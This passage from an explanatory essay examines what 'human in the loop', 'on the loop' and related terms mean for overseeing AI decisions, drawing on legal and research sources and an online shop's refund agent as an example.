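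DiNapoli sees the flexibility as a strength. He compares the standard to the "reasonable person" in the law of negligence, and cites the duty in the laws of war to take "all feasible precautions". But judges have applied the reasonable-person standard to many cases and published their conclusions. Military targeting rarely reaches a court, and DiNapoli himself describes the setting as inherently secretive.

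"Meaningful human control" is therefore vague too, but about *how much* control is enough, which "in the loop" doesn't address. An inattentive operator does not have meaningful control under any of the organisations' four definitions. Under DiNapoli's, the system might still qualify if its engineers had exercised enough control beforehand.

### "Humanwashing"

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that the loop metaphor does harm when people apply it to AI systems that make decisions. They use "humanwashing", by analogy with "greenwashing", for language that presents a system in the best possible light and leaves out its potential drawbacks.

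They accept that Sheridan's remote robots had real feedback loops, but argue that in a decision system, data arrive from many sources and the decision does not normally return to those sources. "In the loop" then blurs the difference between being in control and merely being informed, which is what the phrase means in an office. If a loan officer receives a list of the software's decisions, a bank could truthfully say that the officer is in the loop and let customers think the officer makes those decisions.

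The claim that decision systems have no loop is too broad. *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* (2023) describes a loop in which sensors record the surroundings, a model turns the data into a result, and the result becomes a command that changes the surroundings. A refund agent that reads a bank's error message and tries again is also in a loop. The claim fits a single loan decision better, although a bank that retrains its model on later defaults still closes a slow loop. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that learning can form a loop, but point out that nobody designs learning loops to provide oversight.

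Their evidence comes mostly from other people's research. Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed more than a hundred studies and found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Working together lowered performance in decision tasks and where the AI was better than the people, but raised it in creative tasks and where the AI was not better.

This is good evidence against the idea that adding a person automatically improves decisions. But the comparison is with whichever of the two does better alone. If software is right 90 percent of the time, a person 80 percent and the two together 86 percent, the combination counts as a loss even though it beats the person alone. Average performance is also a poor guide to rare disasters, which are often the reason for including a person.

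Wilson and colleagues identify a legal motive for humanwashing. A proposed EU directive on AI liability, since withdrawn, would not have covered systems in which a human played a role. This gave suppliers a reason to claim a human in the loop without being more specific. Wilson and colleagues do not measure how often companies make such misleading claims. They plan to survey people who work with AI about how often they override it, and to observe them at work.

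In the meantime, they suggest that anyone who encounters the phrase ask whether it refers to training the system or to making decisions with it. If it refers to decisions, the next questions are what effect the person is supposed to have and whether there is evidence of that effect. If the person has no evident effect, they consider the claim likely to be humanwashing.

### What the person is there to do

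Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, define a human in the loop as somebody involved in a particular decision made together with an algorithm. They do not require the person to be effective, because they want to describe what lawmakers ask for. They also call their own definition misleading, since it hides the people who design the system, choose its data and put its conclusions into practice. Whether someone counts as in the loop also depends on where the loop is drawn. Nobody is in the loop that moves a modern lift up and down, but a passenger is in the loop that chooses the floor.

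They think lawmakers should first decide what the person is meant to do. They list nine possible roles, and one person may fill several. The table applies these roles to an online shop whose agent reads complaints and issues refunds.

| Role | What an employee might do | What the employee needs |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Change a refund of 400 dollars that should be 40 | The order record, and power to change the amount |
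| Resilience | Stop the agent when it starts paying everybody twice, and take over | A stop button and recent practice |
| Justificatory | Explain to a customer why the agent refused | The agent's actual reasons |
| Dignitary | Listen to a customer whom the agent suspects of fraud | Time, and some freedom to respond |
| Accountability | Answer for wrong refunds | Power, information and time, if the blame is to be fair |
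| Stand-in | Show an auditor that somebody is involved | A name on a form |
| Friction | Slow down a fraudster who files 10,000 claims overnight | Permission to be slow |
| Warm body | Keep a job | A salary |
| Interface | Turn an upset customer's story into entries on a form | Patience, and knowledge of the system |

Correction covers more than arithmetic. The employee might make an exception for a customer who missed the deadline while in hospital, or notice that the agent treats one group of customers worse than another. Such unequal treatment is almost impossible to notice one claim at a time, so the employee also needs statistics.

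A corrector can help and still leave many errors. Crootof and colleagues describe a Michigan system that accused people of benefit fraud. An audit found that 93 percent of its accusations were wrong, compared with 44 percent of those that a person had reviewed.

The roles can also conflict. A manager who rewards employees for fast refund approvals weakens friction and probably correction. A more accurate agent reduces the need for correction, but a customer accused of fraud may still want to talk to a person. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop are now stand-ins. They also warn that professionals who want to protect their jobs often present themselves as correctors.

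DiNapoli sees the list as a reason to drop the phrase, because a warm body is in the loop just as much as a corrector is. Crootof and colleagues instead want lawmakers to specify the role and then regulate the whole system. Otherwise lawmakers may fall into the "MABA-MABA trap", named after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at", where they notice something the machine does badly and add a person to do it without checking whether the person can. In 16 known cases, Tesla's Autopilot returned control to the driver less than a second before a crash.

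For the refund agent, regulating the whole system might mean rules about testing, what the employee's screen shows and how many claims one person handles in an hour. *Humans Outside the Loop* similarly proposes shifting liability from people in the loop to people outside it.

Such regulation can be expensive. American guidelines on how people interact with the systems in nuclear plants are 563 pages long. Crootof and colleagues take their successful examples from nuclear power, railways and medical devices, and concede that heavy regulation may be less warranted where lives are not at stake. A shop could get much of the benefit by writing down which of the nine roles its employee has.

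### Putting the AI in the loop

*Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) argues that many systems labelled "human in the loop" are actually "AI in the loop". On a video service, a person may correct the recommendations, but the AI decides what to show, so the human is in the loop. In the paper's other example, a physician prescribes oral steroids for a diabetic patient's injured knee, and software suggests reconsidering. Here the AI is in the loop, because the physician makes the decision and could treat the patient without the software.

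The distinction is useful for testing. If the shop's agent decides on refunds, the shop can count how many it gets right. If employees decide and the software advises them, the shop should measure the software's accuracy and also compare how well employees decide with and without it, because they may ignore good advice or follow bad advice. Natarajan and colleagues consider tests that remove a component to be essential for AI-in-the-loop systems, and useful but not essential for human-in-the-loop systems.

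It is less useful for deciding what to call a system. In their scheme, fraud detection has a human in the loop if AI flags transactions and people confirm them, while a physician who chooses from an AI's list of treatment plans has AI in the loop. Yet a person makes the final decision in both cases. They also concede that the two kinds are usually nested. A well-defined task within a diagnosis, such as identifying drug interactions, has a human in the loop, but the diagnosis as a whole has AI in the loop. The label therefore still depends on where one draws the system's boundary, as it did with cruise control.

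Usage of the new term already varies. *AI-Assisted Data Extraction for Systematic Reviews in Education* (2025) describes a process in which software extracts data from research papers and a researcher checks every item. It calls this "human in the loop" because the AI does most of the work. If the label depended on who decides, the process would be "AI in the loop".

The same reversal has had other names. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) uses "machine/algorithm-in-the-loop" when AI advises and a person makes the final decision, and the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman preferred to put computers in the loop. Wilson and colleagues object that the reversal still implies a loop and reduces the many ways of combining people and machines to one dimension.

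Some people also speak of a human "over" or "above" the loop. Singapore's 2020 framework uses "over" to mean "on". "Above" may suggest a more senior person, but readers still can't tell whether that person has five seconds to object or reads a report at the end of the month.

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) offers a more promising repair by classifying the ways an arrangement with a human in the loop can fail. It finds that the failures are often out of the person's control, and suggests that the law distinguish between arrangements when assigning responsibility, so that the person does not become a scapegoat. This repair adds no new preposition to "in", "on" and "out of", but lawmakers would have to learn the classification.

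### The case for keeping them

The Pentagon already left the phrase "human in the loop" out of Directive 3000.09, but officers kept telling people that policy required one. According to the Providence article, its author has lost count of the officials who have told audiences this, and an essay in War Room describes a human in the loop for lethal decisions as current policy. A definition in the directive might have prevented some of this, though it might not have reached people who hadn't read the directive.

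The phrase can be useful in a rule, as it is in American regulations on systems that automatically stop a train to prevent an accident. According to Crootof and colleagues, designers must keep the operator "in the loop" for at least thirty minutes at a time. They must also give the operator adequate warning before action is needed, and timely feedback on what the automation is doing and why. This use is close to the engineers' sense of an active person with current information, and the rest of the rule specifies what designers must provide.

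Even DiNapoli accepts that loops may be useful for describing isolated and well-defined cycles of decisions, such as approving a refund. He also uses the old terms to explain the ones he proposes instead. He describes control during operation as roughly equivalent to a human in the loop, and oversight as roughly equivalent to a human on the loop.

The best defence of the terms is that they are short, many people already know them, and they work once the speaker names the loop, the action and the time allowed. The shop could describe its refund agent in either of these ways:

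- **In the loop:** An employee has a day to approve each refund over 100 dollars, and the agent sends nothing without an answer.
- **On the loop:** The agent announces each refund over 100 dollars, and sends it after ten minutes unless an employee objects.

The two prepositions mark what happens if nobody answers, which "meaningful human control" and "AI in the loop" do not.

For one agent, a full description is just as clear without the label. A company with 40 agents might still want to use the labels as short headings for groups of them, as long as the descriptions stay attached. The risk is that somebody could copy a heading into a brochure without its description.

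Neither naming the loop, the action and the time nor Cheng and Cheng's scheme for routing approvals shows whether the employee reads the claims. The shop could test this by mixing 20 false claims a month with the real ones and counting how many the employee refuses. If the employee refuses only two, sending more refunds for approval is unlikely to help, and the shop needs another safeguard.
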